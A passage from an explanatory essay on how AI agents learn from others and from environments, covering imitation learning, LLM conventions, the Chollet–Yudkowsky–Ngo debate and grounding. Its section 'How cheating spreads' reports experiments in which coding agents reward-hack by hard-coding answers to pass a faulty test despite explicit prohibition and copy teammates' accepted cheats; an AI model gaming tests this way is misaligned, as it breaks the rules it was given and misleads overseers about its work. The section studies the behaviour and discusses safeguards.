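The agent therefore needed more than the expert's presence. The researchers had to give the network an extra training task that made it attend to the other player, whereas babies seem to be born with some interest in other people. The researchers also had to keep the worlds at the right level of difficulty, making them harder only when the agent was copying well. An earlier version of the paper, *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), compares this to Vygotsky's zone of proximal development.

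These results are among the clearest support for the practical claim about society in artificial agents. The agent learned something with an expert around that the same algorithm didn't learn on its own. But a better exploration method might have found the order without help, and Bhoopchand and colleagues accept that entirely different ingredients might also work.

After training, the researchers froze the network's weights and tested the agent in worlds it had never seen. In 1,000 trials, the expert showed it one of the two correct directions, and every correct lap the agent completed went in that direction. The agent also learned from recordings of a human player, though they all came from one member of the team. The tests don't show whether the agent remembered the order of the colors or just the path between the spheres, which the researchers could have checked by moving the spheres when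 the expert left.

The agent also copied experts too readily. When the expert demonstrated a wrong order, the agent copied it and kept following it after the expert had gone, losing points. It had trained only with nearly perfect experts. Children also copy useless steps, but they take some account of how much a teacher knows. Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest training agents with experts of varying quality so that the agents learn whom to copy.

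*The SocialAI School* (2023) widened the range of social skills that agents can practice. It provides software for building small environments, modeled on research with infants, to test agents on pointing, following another's attention and swapping roles with a partner.

### Language models that settle on a convention

Language models have already taken in a lot of human culture from text, so it is less obvious what they could learn from each other. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) studied this with groups of 24 agents, all running on the same model. In each round of their game, two randomly selected agents each chose a letter from a list of ten. Both gained points if their letters matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent could see the results of its last five rounds, but its instructions didn't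 mention that it belonged to a group.

Every group still agreed on a single letter. The researchers tried four models, and all but the oldest, Llama 2, agreed at about the same speed. Groups of 200 agents also agreed. In one set of tests with only two letters, agents repeated their letter 99.4% of the time after a match and switched 97.3% of the time after failing to match. A letter that gets slightly ahead produces more matches, so more agents repeat it, until the other letter disappears.

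Some letters won more often than others, even when single agents had shown no preference for them. This bias came from how agents reacted to their early rounds. In one example, an agent that remembered failing first with M against Q and then with Q against M chose M next 85% of the time. When the researchers swapped the letters throughout its memory, it chose Q only 45% of the time. A group's choice can therefore depend on a bias that doesn't show in an agent's first choice.

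Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the models might simply recognize the game and its expected outcome from their training data. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) replied in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that models asked about the game answered as if they were playing against one opponent. If each pair had kept using its first successful letter, as the models recommended, the group would have remained divided.

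The reply deals well with the idea that the models were following a script for the whole group. It doesn't rule out that the models learned from text to repeat whatever has just worked, and Flint Ashery and colleagues say this would not undermine their result. The interaction led the models to choose a particular letter. This is a much smaller achievement than that of the deaf children in Nicaragua, who created a language together, since the models already had one.

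The researchers also tested whether a few agents could change a convention. Once a group had agreed on a letter, they added agents that always gave a different one. When there were enough of these agents, everyone else switched. It took more of them to replace a letter that groups tended to favor. In similar experiments with people, about a quarter of the group was enough.

### How cheating spreads

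Agents can also pick up habits that their developers have forbidden. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with language models that write code. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. The experiments involved six main models and 20,111 agents, counting each session in which a model submitted work as one agent, and most of them used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

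Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests, one of which expected a wrong answer. For example, a test might expect 3 + 4 to equal 8. A program that adds correctly would fail this test, but an agent could cheat by writing a program that returns 8 for those two numbers and adds normally otherwise. The instructions prohibited this and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Only 7% of gpt-5.6-luna agents cheated when they worked alone.

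Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code. The record labeled code as accepted if it had passed the visible tests, including the faulty test. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. This doesn't prove that the agents were copying, because a problem that leads one agent to cheat may lead its teammates to cheat too. In later experiments, Vaid therefore planted cheats in the record and compared agents on the same problems.

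| Model | No cheats in the record | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% cheated | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The first model cheated fairly often even without an example, probably because of the instructions. In another experiment, telling agents that their code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests led 30 of 68 to cheat while working alone. Agents can therefore start cheating without the influence of other agents that cheat.

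Claude Opus 5.5 was not easily influenced. In all 84 sessions where it saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test. This result can't be generalized to all Claude models, because Vaid tested no other Anthropic model and notes that in research by Hu and colleagues, the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats much more often than GPT-5.5 did.

An accepted cheat may spread because it seems permitted or because agents learn from it a method that works. Vaid found evidence for both. When the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheat, copying fell sharply, from 96% to 68%, but most agents still cheated. In another test, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw its decisions cheated.

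The source of the code sometimes made little difference. When agents working alone saw a working cheat, the number that cheated rose from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60, and telling them that it came from a teammate had no further effect. The agents wrote their own versions instead of copying the code. They seem to have picked up an idea and a sense of whether it was allowed, but nothing suggests that they became better programmers.

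Cheating could also spread through large groups. Vaid built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbors, and planted one persistent cheater in each network. Nothing was labeled as accepted. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Agents rarely cheated if none of their neighbors had (2%), but often did if at least one had (44%).

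The habit of cheating did not always last. After seeing an accepted cheat, agents cheated on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had seen an empty record. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39% of the time. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem. The models' weights never changed, so any lasting influence had to come from what the agents could still read.

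### What this means for alignment

Developers working on alignment, the effort to make AI systems follow the goals and rules that people intend, often test one agent at a time. But an agent that behaves well alone may behave differently once it can see what others do. The letter game shows this for a harmless preference, and Vaid's experiments show it for breaking an explicit rule. Testers can check for this by planting misconduct among an agent's teammates, as Vaid did, and seeing whether the agent joins in.

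Agents can also influence each other for the better. When one cheater in a group of six left no label of approval, 61 of 80 agents followed its example. One warning from an honest teammate reduced the number to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. The order of events also matters. In another experiment, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the record had no labels, but 82% did if the record showed that the cheat had already been accepted. This may help explain why, in a study by Paglieri and colleagues that Vaid describes, agents reported cheating to their group but failed to stop it.

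Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure that warnings reach the team first. These precautions are sensible for programming, where someone can write a better test, but they are harder to apply to work whose quality is difficult to check. It is also unknown whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop them from spreading, or whether a model trained on accepted cheats would keep cheating.

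If developers hid agents' work from each other entirely, the agents would lose the benefits of learning together. DeepMind's agent that learned from an expert needed to see what the expert was doing, and it copied good and bad routes alike. Training agents to judge which examples to follow would preserve more of the benefit. Claude Opus 5.5's behavior suggests that this is possible for at least one kind of cheating, though nobody has yet shown which part of its training produced that behavior.

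## Chollet, Yudkowsky and Ngo on what an environment contributes

The hide-and-seek agents faced new problems over hundreds of millions of games but learned little that was useful elsewhere. A richer environment might have made them more general, or a better learning algorithm might have let them learn more from the same environment. People who write about the risks of AI have argued over this for years. One of the clearest exchanges, in late 2017, began as an argument about how suddenly AI might overtake people.

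An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which an AI slightly better than people at solving problems designs a better AI, which designs an even better one, and so on until AI is far ahead of people. François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras and the ARC-AGI tests, argued against the idea in his essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion." Eliezer Yudkowsky replied almost passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded.

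### Chollet's case

Chollet's central claim is that intelligence is situational. He sees the brain as one part of a system that also includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture, and concludes that improving the brain alone cannot make a mind arbitrarily intelligent.

Chollet supports this with the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no problem-solving method does better than chance when averaged over all possible problems. Chollet concludes that general intelligence does not exist and that intelligence is always specialized for being a particular kind of creature, such as an octopus or a human. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, because it is built to expect hands that grab, a mouth that sucks and eyes on a moving head.

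Chollet also cites children who grow up outside human culture. He says they become "effectively animals" and can never learn language. This overstates the evidence, since cases like Genie's mix isolation with abuse and neglect, but children clearly need other people to develop normally.

Finally, Chollet argues that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in books, computers, mathematics and other products of civilization. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would never have learned to read and would have met few intellectual challenges. Even today, people with very high IQs don't take over the world. Chollet infers that our environment now limits us more than our brains do, and that an AI with a better brain would run into the same limit.

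None of this requires an AI to have arms and legs. But if Chollet is right, an agent with no culture to draw on would remain limited no matter how good its algorithm was. That is close to the claim that agents need a society, even in principle, to learn as humans do.

### Predicting coin flips

Yudkowsky accepts the theorem but argues that it has little bearing on the real world. Suppose someone flips a coin three times and all eight possible sequences are equally likely. After two heads, the third flip is just as likely to be tails as heads, so no method of predicting it does better than guessing. The same would be true after a thousand heads. In the real world, though, a coin that has landed heads a thousand times will very probably land heads again. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson also objected to Chollet's use of the theorem, which he called trivial because it concerns problems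 chosen at random.

In a world with patterns, some learners can handle more environments than others. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a series of ways to predict coin flips. The simplest always gives heads a probability of 0.73. A more general method is Laplace's rule of succession, which starts with no idea how often the coin lands heads. After M heads and N tails, it gives:

P(next flip is heads) = (M + 1) ÷ (M + N + 2)

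Before any flips, this is 1 ÷ 2. After 7 heads and 93 tails, it is 8 ÷ 102, or about 0.08. A person is even more general, because they can also notice the order of the flips. The table shows roughly what each would predict after 100 flips.

| What the first 100 flips look like | Fixed guess | Laplace's rule | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73 heads in no particular order | 0.73 | 0.73 | about 0.73 |
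| 7 heads in no particular order | 0.73 | 0.08 | about 0.07 |
| Heads, tails, tails, repeated, with tails due next | 0.73 | 0.34 | close to 0 |

The fixed guess works for one kind of coin, Laplace's rule works for any coin with a steady bias, and a person can also handle simple repeating patterns. The most general method in Yudkowsky's series is Solomonoff induction, which considers every program that could have produced the flips and gives more weight to shorter ones. It could learn any pattern that a short program can generate, but no real computer can carry it out.

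This is a good reply to the claim that general intelligence doesn't exist. People solve a much wider range of real problems than octopuses do, even though no learner is best at every conceivable problem. As Yudkowsky points out, people have walked on the Moon, though they did not evolve there, because the physical laws they had learned on Earth still held.

The coin example is less helpful on how much experience a learner needs. A learner can watch more flips whatever it predicts, but an agent in Montezuma's Revenge has to find the key before it can learn that the key is worth anything. Yudkowsky agrees that every learner needs some experience but objects that this doesn't mean it needs a lot. He asks why it would matter if an AI took three days to learn to use an octopus's body. His reasoning is sound, but only experiments can show whether such learning would take days or decades.

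### A brain in the wrong body

Yudkowsky also uses coins to describe two ways a brain might be built for a human body. The part that controls movement might never adapt, like the fixed guess. Or it might adapt, like a version of Laplace's rule that starts as if it had already seen 72 heads and 26 tails. Its first prediction is (72 + 1) ÷ (98 + 2) = 0.73, the same as the fixed guess.

Now suppose the coin lands heads only 7% of the time. After 1,000 flips with 70 heads, the biased version of Laplace's rule estimates (73 + 70) ÷ (100 + 1,000) = 0.13. After 10,000 flips with 700 heads, it estimates about 0.08. The ordinary rule reaches 0.07 after the first 1,000 flips. Strong expectations can therefore slow learning without preventing it.

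Yudkowsky thinks it is an open empirical question which of these two descriptions is right, and that the answer matters little for AI. People could probably learn to steer an octopus-like robot from a console, as they learn to drive cars and fly airplanes, or they could train a program to steer it. An AI could also practice with many randomly generated bodies until it could learn to use any new one quickly.

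The console example changes Chollet's thought experiment, because the person at the controls still has hands and a lifetime of practice with them. The Atari robot is a closer comparison. Its policies did worse on a second robot of the same design but improved with more practice, much like the biased version of Laplace's rule. This is evidence that a controller can adapt to a slightly different body, though an octopus's body would differ far more.

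### Why children depend on other people

Yudkowsky's reply about isolated children is based on evolution. If something is always present in a species' environment, genes that rely on it can spread, because relying on it does no harm. For example, the parts of the brain that process vision don't develop well without light. If one child in ten had grown up in darkness and seen light only as an adult, Yudkowsky thinks people would probably have evolved to do without early light. The eye might have sent the brain made-up shapes to practice on.

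Children have always grown up around other people, so their brains may well have come to depend on company in the same way. That doesn't show that every possible mind must depend on it. There was never any selection pressure for brains that could learn without company, and engineers can build things that evolution never did, such as car wheels and steel frames for skyscrapers.

This is Yudkowsky's strongest reply. Even if the developmental claim is true, the in-principle claim doesn't follow, because we can't infer what a designed mind would need from facts about children. But the reply doesn't show that such a mind could do without a society.

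Besides triggering children's development, other people teach them a language, a way of counting and discoveries that are too recent for evolution to have built into the brain. An AI would have to get this knowledge from people or work it out again. Yudkowsky answers that humanity worked it out itself, since "we didn't learn from aliens." But that took many people thousands of years, so his reply holds only if machines can do it much faster.

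### Is Go a fair analogy?

Yudkowsky's evidence for that speed came from the board game Go. DeepMind's program AlphaGo first learned from records of human games, but its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. Before each move, it looked ahead through possible continuations, which usually led to a better move than its neural network's first guess. Training then adjusted the network to bring its first guesses closer to those better moves.

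AlphaGo Zero became far better at Go than any human in three days. Yudkowsky (2017) stresses in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* that it did so without anything people had learned about the game over many centuries, and that it ended up stronger than the versions that had used human games. He saw this as evidence against the economist Robin Hanson, who expected AI to advance through accumulated knowledge and many specialized parts made by different companies. The result also bears on Chollet's point about civilization, because a single program surpassed what a whole culture had learned about Go.

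AlphaGo Zero is decisive evidence that an agent can learn Go without a body, teacher or culture, though its opponent did improve as it did. But Go is unusually well suited to this kind of learning, because a computer can simulate the game perfectly, play millions of games without acting in the physical world, and always tell who won. Antikythera's *Other Minds* points out that AlphaGo kept no memory of its earlier thoughts or plans, which did it little harm because the board shows nearly everything a player needs. People had also contributed by inventing a game deep enough to reward so much practice.

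A scientist studying a new disease has none of these advantages. The rules are unknown, an experiment may take months, and thinking harder can't replace the result. Yudkowsky anticipated this objection. He granted that Go is a closed system and that AlphaGo is not generally intelligent, but argued that his opponents would now need to assume that the world contains many facts that people learned over centuries and that even a very fast thinker could not learn quickly. He suggested writing this assumption down and watching for evidence against it.

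The assumption is plausible for some subjects and not for others. Mathematics is much like Go, because a computer can check a proof. Medicine is less like it, although an AI could read in a few days what doctors have taken centuries to find out. Most language models since then have started from what people have written, as the first AlphaGo started from human games and AlphaGo Zero did not. In a later comment on Yudkowsky's post, Daniel Kokotajlo, who works on AI forecasts, noted that much of the post also applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early language models, because a simple design with a lot of computing power beat more specialized programs. That supports Yudkowsky against Hanson on design, but these models relied on human culture, so they don't show that the result from Go extends to other subjects.

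Yudkowsky's other replies about civilization are weaker. He concludes that human brains combine inefficiently from a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, beat thousands of people who discussed their moves on an online forum and were led by four chess masters. But voting on each move is a poor model of a civilization, in which people divide up work and pass results on to later generations. Kasparov had also grown up learning from other players.

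Chollet and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether brains limit progress. Yudkowsky imagined AI researchers who think 1,000 times faster but can't run new physics or biology experiments, and supposed that they might speed up progress by only a factor of 50. Even that would be a big change, and it is hard to reconcile with Chollet's claim that brains were never a significant bottleneck. Chollet also argued that science has advanced at a roughly steady pace even as its tools have improved. Yudkowsky mostly agreed about recent history, but blamed the steady pace on badly run human institutions.

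The computer scientist Boaz Barak took a position between them in a blog post that December. He agreed with Chollet that intelligence alone rarely explains a person's influence, but he thought science was speeding up because each advance provides tools for the next. On this view, AI could speed up science a great deal and still be one tool among many.

### Easy paths and hard paths

Chollet and Yudkowsky mostly argued about what an intelligent system can do once it exists. Richard Ngo's post *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development* (2020) asks which environments would produce such a system. Ngo uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that can do a wide range of tasks about as well as people can.

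Ngo's argument relies on the idea of a loss landscape. Loss is a measure of how badly a network does on its training task, such as the penalty for predicting the wrong word. It depends on the network's weights, so we can picture every possible setting of the weights as a place on a map and the loss as the height of the ground there. Training usually moves downhill in small steps:

w ← w − η∇L(w)

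Here w stands for all the weights, L(w) is the loss, ∇L(w) is the direction in which the loss rises most steeply, and η is the step size. The environment shapes the loss because it determines which behavior does well.

Suppose a network has only one weight, which starts at a point where the loss is 0.5. To the left, the loss falls steadily to 0.2, where the network has memorized some useful tricks. To the right, it rises to 0.6 before falling to 0.1, where the network has learned the task in a way that would carry over to other tasks. Training goes left and stops at 0.2.

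An environment can therefore fail to produce general intelligence in two ways. General intelligence might do no better there than a set of tricks, as in Freeway, where an agent can get a perfect score by using patterns in the traffic. Or it might do better, but no series of small improvements leads to it.

According to the easy paths hypothesis, many environments avoid both problems. Generally intelligent networks do much better in them than other networks, and training can produce such networks. According to the hard paths hypothesis, such environments are rare, even among complicated ones made up of many tasks. Researchers would then have to find the right features of an environment, which might include other learning agents, realistic simulations or certain kinds of human feedback.

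Ngo leaned toward hard paths because programs had mastered chess, Go and the strategy game StarCraft while remaining unable to do anything else. Many people had expected these games to require general intelligence. Neural networks can memorize even random answers, so a good score in training doesn't guarantee broader understanding. Researchers also can never train a system on every kind of task they want it to handle.

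These examples show that a hard task doesn't necessarily produce a general learner. They are weaker evidence about the effects of training on many environments, because each program learned a single game. Oh and colleagues trained a learning rule on 57 Atari games, and it also worked in environments that looked nothing like Atari.

### Why our own evolution is weak evidence

An obvious objection is that humans became generally intelligent in an environment nobody designed, so an environment that produces general intelligence can't be very hard to create.

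Ngo replies that we could not have found ourselves anywhere else. Suppose half of all environments that could support life eventually produce general intelligence. Anyone who wonders about the question will live in one that did. Now suppose only one in a billion does. Anyone who wonders will still live in one that did, as long as there is at least one. The observation has a probability of 1 either way, so by Bayes' rule:

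odds of easy paths after observing it = odds before × (1 ÷ 1)

Our existence shows that at least one environment can produce general intelligence, but it doesn't change the odds that such environments are common. This reasoning is disputed. Some philosophers think our existence should make us favor theories that predict more observers, which would include theories on which general intelligence evolves easily.

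If counting environments doesn't help, we can look for what is special about our own. Ngo lists several features that may have mattered, including large groups, hunting together, long childhoods, teaching, nimble fingers and the ability to make many sounds. Nearly all involve bodies or other people. If human intelligence needed all of them at once, it may be hard to design an environment that works as well.

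Ngo also proposes a thought experiment in which an animal species is given as many neurons as humans have, without its brain becoming heavier or using more energy. Its body stays the same, but its brain can keep evolving for about a hundred million years without any contact with humans. If easy paths are common, many species should become intelligent enough to do advanced mathematics. Ngo expects most would not. Some live alone and have little use for language, some can't handle tools, and some might dominate other animals so easily that further intelligence would bring no benefit.

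One reader suggested elephants as an example, since they are social, live a long time, have huge brains and can pick things up. Ngo answered that we can learn little from the fact that elephants didn't become as intelligent as humans, because if they had, they would be the ones asking about primates. The argument depends on the claim that elephants wouldn't become that intelligent however much time they had.

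Nobody can run this experiment, so it shows what Ngo's view implies more than it supports that view. Ngo acknowledges that other animals aren't independent cases. They share ancestors with us, so they also share some traits that may have helped, such as choosing mates. An AI would lack these traits unless someone provided them.

### The replies and Ngo's concession

In the comments, one reader argued that AI was limited by computing power and algorithms, not environments. The reader said that nobody had failed at Go for lack of a good simulator, and that adding hundreds more Atari games would not have solved Montezuma's Revenge. Ngo agreed that the case for environments as the bottleneck was weaker for 2020 than for the decades to come. But he suggested that if researchers suddenly had algorithms from ten years in the future and 10,000 times as much computing power, environments would be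 the bottleneck if they didn't know what to train their systems on.

Another reader pointed out that AI could skip some of the obstacles humans faced. When language first evolved, being able to speak or understand it was of little use unless others could too, whereas an AI can start with an enormous amount of human writing. The reader thought that GPT-3, which OpenAI had just released, already had many human-like concepts and was held back by its design, not its environment. Ngo accepted the point about language and changed the post to reflect it.

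Ngo also conceded that GPT-3 was evidence for "the environment not mattering as much as I thought." But he doubted that it could reason, and thought that training on text alone might stop helping before a later version could reason. He saw GPT-3's success with language, like the success of chess and Go programs, as evidence that training a system to do one task well may not be enough to make it generally intelligent, though he considered the evidence from GPT-3 significantly weaker.

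### What later progress implies

Later language models did learn to reason, but their developers used more than text. Beginning with OpenAI's o1, they also trained models by reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check. Companies now build environments for many other tasks. Chris Barber and Denain describe this industry in a newsletter for the research group Epoch AI, based on what 18 people in the industry told them around the start of 2026. A model might have to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing on a copy of a travel website, or make a table in a spreadsheet program.

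Barber and Denain call the supply of such tasks "a key bottleneck," much as Ngo predicted. The main difficulty is making large numbers of good tasks, rather than paying for them. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, and spending on environments is small compared with spending on computing power.

A task must also be neither too easy nor too hard. In a common method, the model tries a task many times, and training compares each reward with the average. If one attempt in 64 succeeds and earns a reward of 1, the average is about 0.016. That attempt is 0.984 above average, so training makes its approach more likely. If all 64 attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing, which corresponds to flat ground in Ngo's landscape. People in the industry want the model to succeed at least 2% or 3% of the time at first, and may drop a task once it succeeds about 70% of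 the time.

Varied environments also help agents learn. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes one project that found steady gains across 400 environments and another that generated more than 1,000 and improved agents' results on unfamiliar tests. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that agents may learn only surface patterns if their environments are too similar. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) reports that language agents' performance often collapses when an environment's rules change. *SPADE* (2026) concludes from several projects that the order and difficulty of training tasks matter at least as much as the choice of algorithm.

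Environments have therefore turned out to matter, though not quite in the way Ngo's list of human traits suggests. A copied website doesn't give a model a long childhood or nimble fingers. The models probably get by without these because they begin with text written by people who had them. This strengthens the practical claim about society in one sense, since the models got language from human culture instead of having to discover it themselves, but it weakens the idea that an AI has to grow up among others to benefit from their culture.

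The success of text also doesn't show that easy paths are common. Researchers tried many environments, and the ones that worked best got the most attention, so text might be one of very few that could have worked. Ngo raised the same problem about human evolution.

The need for so many custom environments may also mean that the models learn poorly. In November 2025 the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that models "generalize dramatically worse than people." Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argued in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that if AI were close to learning as people do, there would be little point in teaching it each skill separately. People don't need separate training for every website they visit. This is good evidence that the models don't yet learn as people do, but weaker evidence about how capable they can become, since companies can keep adding skills.

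### How soon, and how controllable

If Chollet is right, there should be plenty of time to adapt. His essay described superhuman AI as the work of a whole civilization over centuries, with no single system getting far ahead of the rest. The speed of recent progress counts against this. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, reports that the evaluation group METR found Anthropic was making progress on well-defined tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI itself probably caused most of the increase. Chollet could reply that people and tools are still improving together, but the recent pace is far from the steady one he described.

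Yudkowsky thinks an AI could improve quickly once it no longer depended on people for knowledge. Go programs went from losing against professionals to far surpassing them in about two years, without redesigning themselves. A general AI that improved this fast would leave people little time to notice that it had the wrong goals.

Ngo's hypothesis implied a longer wait, because finding the right environments would take time. In 2022, when Daniel Filan asked him for a date in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, Ngo deferred to a report whose median was around 2045 or 2050. Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) argues that better environments had already driven much of the recent progress and would probably sustain it without a sudden jump. But AI that could build good environments for itself might speed up progress, which would remove the delay Ngo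 expected.

Forecasters still disagree about how far AI can go without new experience. In November 2026, Patel, Kokotajlo and the Google DeepMind researcher Ege Erdil discussed whether AI could keep improving itself with a fixed amount of computing power and roughly fixed data from the outside world (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave it more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. Kokotajlo expected people to lose control within a couple of years unless AI companies slowed down substantially. Patel now expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, mainly because AI research resembles the kind of mathematics in which AI has advanced fastest.

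Environments also affect what an AI is inclined to do. Ngo told Filan that humans are especially good at gathering resources, moving into new territory and fighting because of the environment they evolved in, and are less specialized in mathematical research. An AI trained mostly on research might surpass people at research before it surpassed them at seeking power, and could then help make later systems safe. Ngo offered this as a hope, since a sufficiently capable AI would eventually surpass people at both.

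A badly made environment can also teach the wrong lesson. The people who spoke to Barber and Denain worried most about reward hacking. A model that is supposed to fix a program might look up the solution online, or find a later version of the code that already contains the fix. If the scoring program gives the model full marks, training makes the cheating more likely. Models have become better at avoiding this, but one company founder said it still takes "many many iterations" to make an environment that they can't cheat.

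## What language models learn without a body

A model that learns only from text never sees, touches or moves anything, so it is a good test of how much a learner can get from people's words. Turing doubted that a machine could learn languages without senses and limbs. In 2020, models could already write passable paragraphs, but many researchers thought the models would soon have little more to learn from text.

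### The octopus and the frisbee

The best-known argument for such a limit is a thought experiment in Bender and Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), published in 2020. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is good at finding patterns and learns to predict how B will reply to A. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

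The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, but it can avoid detection by replying "Cool idea, great job!" because B often said that. But when a bear chases A, who has only a few sticks and asks how to make a weapon, the octopus can't give a useful answer.

Bender and Koller define meaning as a set of pairs:

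M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions people use, and I is the set of communicative intents, or what people are trying to get across. M pairs each expression with the intents it can convey. For example, "It's cold in here" might convey a wish for someone to close the window. Understanding an expression means working out the intent behind it. The octopus receives only expressions, so on this account it can't learn what they are about, however many messages it receives.

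When Bender and Koller gave the bear problem to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, it generated "You're not going to get away with this!" A current model would give sensible advice, so the argument has failed as a prediction about what models could write. Bender and Koller expected the octopus to need an endless supply of memorized replies, because people always have new things to say. They underestimated how well a network can generalize. The octopus also had only two people's chat to learn from, while a language model is trained on a great deal of text about bears, sticks and rope. But Bender and Koller had said explicitly that the amount of text would make no difference.

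The argument is stronger as a definition of meaning, but even then it doesn't require a body. Bender and Koller accept that a model could learn some meaning from text paired with photos, or from computer code with example inputs and outputs. This is a significant concession because ordinary text contains a lot of similar material, such as questions followed by answers and recipes followed by complaints about the result.

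Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues (2020), in *Experience Grounds Language*, argued that learners need more than photos. They described five "world scopes," each giving a learner more information than the last: a small collection of text, the Internet, perception, embodiment and society. They asked whether an orange is more like a baseball or a banana. Text might reveal that oranges and baseballs both roll, and video might show that an orange gives a little when squeezed, but they argued that only a learner that had handled all three objects would appreciate that an orange and a baseball have a similar weight and texture. They also expected a learner that had watched endless video but never thrown anything to fail when asked whether a ceramic plate or a paper plate would make a better frisbee. Their example of social learning was a toddler who tries out "You're so lame!" and learns the word's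 effect by watching the reaction.

Bisk and colleagues thought that learning from text was reaching diminishing returns. On a test of predicting a missing word, a roughly tenfold increase in model size had improved the score by only 8 percentage points. Later models kept improving, and they would now answer the frisbee question easily. This doesn't clearly refute Bisk and colleagues, because many of these models also learn from images, and the question has been on the Internet since 2020, so it may be in their training data.

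Ngo, who worked at DeepMind until 2020, recalled on the podcast Manifold that its leaders "really believed that you needed grounded, embodied data in order to be intelligent." Few people there worked on language, he said, and those who did mostly used it to steer agents in simulators. The host, Steve Hsu, guessed that DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, still expects the most advanced AI to learn more as people do, without needing everything humanity has written. That expectation could prove right, even though models have learned much more from text than DeepMind expected.

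### Colors and directions

Researchers can test what text teaches about the senses by choosing a subject that has a known structure. Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues chose color for *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021). They used a system called CIELAB, which gives every color three coordinates: L for lightness, a for its position between green and red, and b for its position between blue and yellow. The distance between two colors is

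ΔE = √[(L₁ − L₂)² + (a₁ − a₂)² + (b₁ − b₂)²]

and it roughly matches how different they look to people. A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, so researchers can measure distances between color words inside the model as well. The two arrangements matched significantly better than chance, and warm colors matched better than cool ones.

The models had therefore learned something about how colors are related, but not which color is which. Similarly, someone with a table of the distances between cities could draw a map without knowing which way was north, and might even draw it as a mirror image. Knowing the actual locations of a few cities would let them correct the map.

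In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, Patel and Pavlick (2022) tried giving models such fixed points. They showed a model small grids written as text, each with a word such as "left" for the position it depicted. Then they tested the model on a related word, such as "right," that was missing from the examples. Smaller models struggled, but the largest, GPT-3, learned the words in the examples and also identified several of the missing ones correctly. Because the grids were text, the model was linking words to patterns of symbols, not to anything it could see. But the result suggests that a model can learn most of the structure from text and then need only a little contact with the world to connect that structure to real things.

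This reverses the order Harnad proposed for human learners, who first learn some words through the senses and then build on them with descriptions. The reversal doesn't make sensory contact unnecessary, and some kinds of contact seem to teach more than others. *Grounding and Distinguishing Conceptual Vocabulary Through Similarity Learning in Embodied Simulations* (2023) reports that, in one experiment, three-dimensional and interactive data worked better than flat images for learning what objects can be used for.

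### Smell, touch and movement

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes a much broader test, which compared four language models' ratings of 4,442 words with those of thousands of people. Seven questions were about qualities not directly tied to the senses, such as how exciting a word is or how easy it is to imagine. Six were about sensing, such as how much people experience a flower by smelling it, and five were about moving particular parts of the body. The models received almost the same instructions as the people.

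People don't agree perfectly with each other about such things, so Xu and colleagues compared how much a model agreed with individual people to how much those people agreed with one another. The table shows the number of questions on which they found no evidence that the model agreed less.

| Model | Learned from | Non-sensory (of 7) | Sensory (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
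| PaLM | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | Text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The models that learned only from text never reached the human standard on sensing or movement. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), an earlier version of the study, gives some of the rank correlations between the models' ratings and people's average ratings. A rank correlation is 1 if both put the words in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. For how good or bad a word is, both GPT models scored above 0.9. For how much people experience something by sight, GPT-3.5 scored 0.27 and GPT-4 scored 0.76. For how much they experience it by moving their feet or legs, the scores were 0.38 and 0.58.

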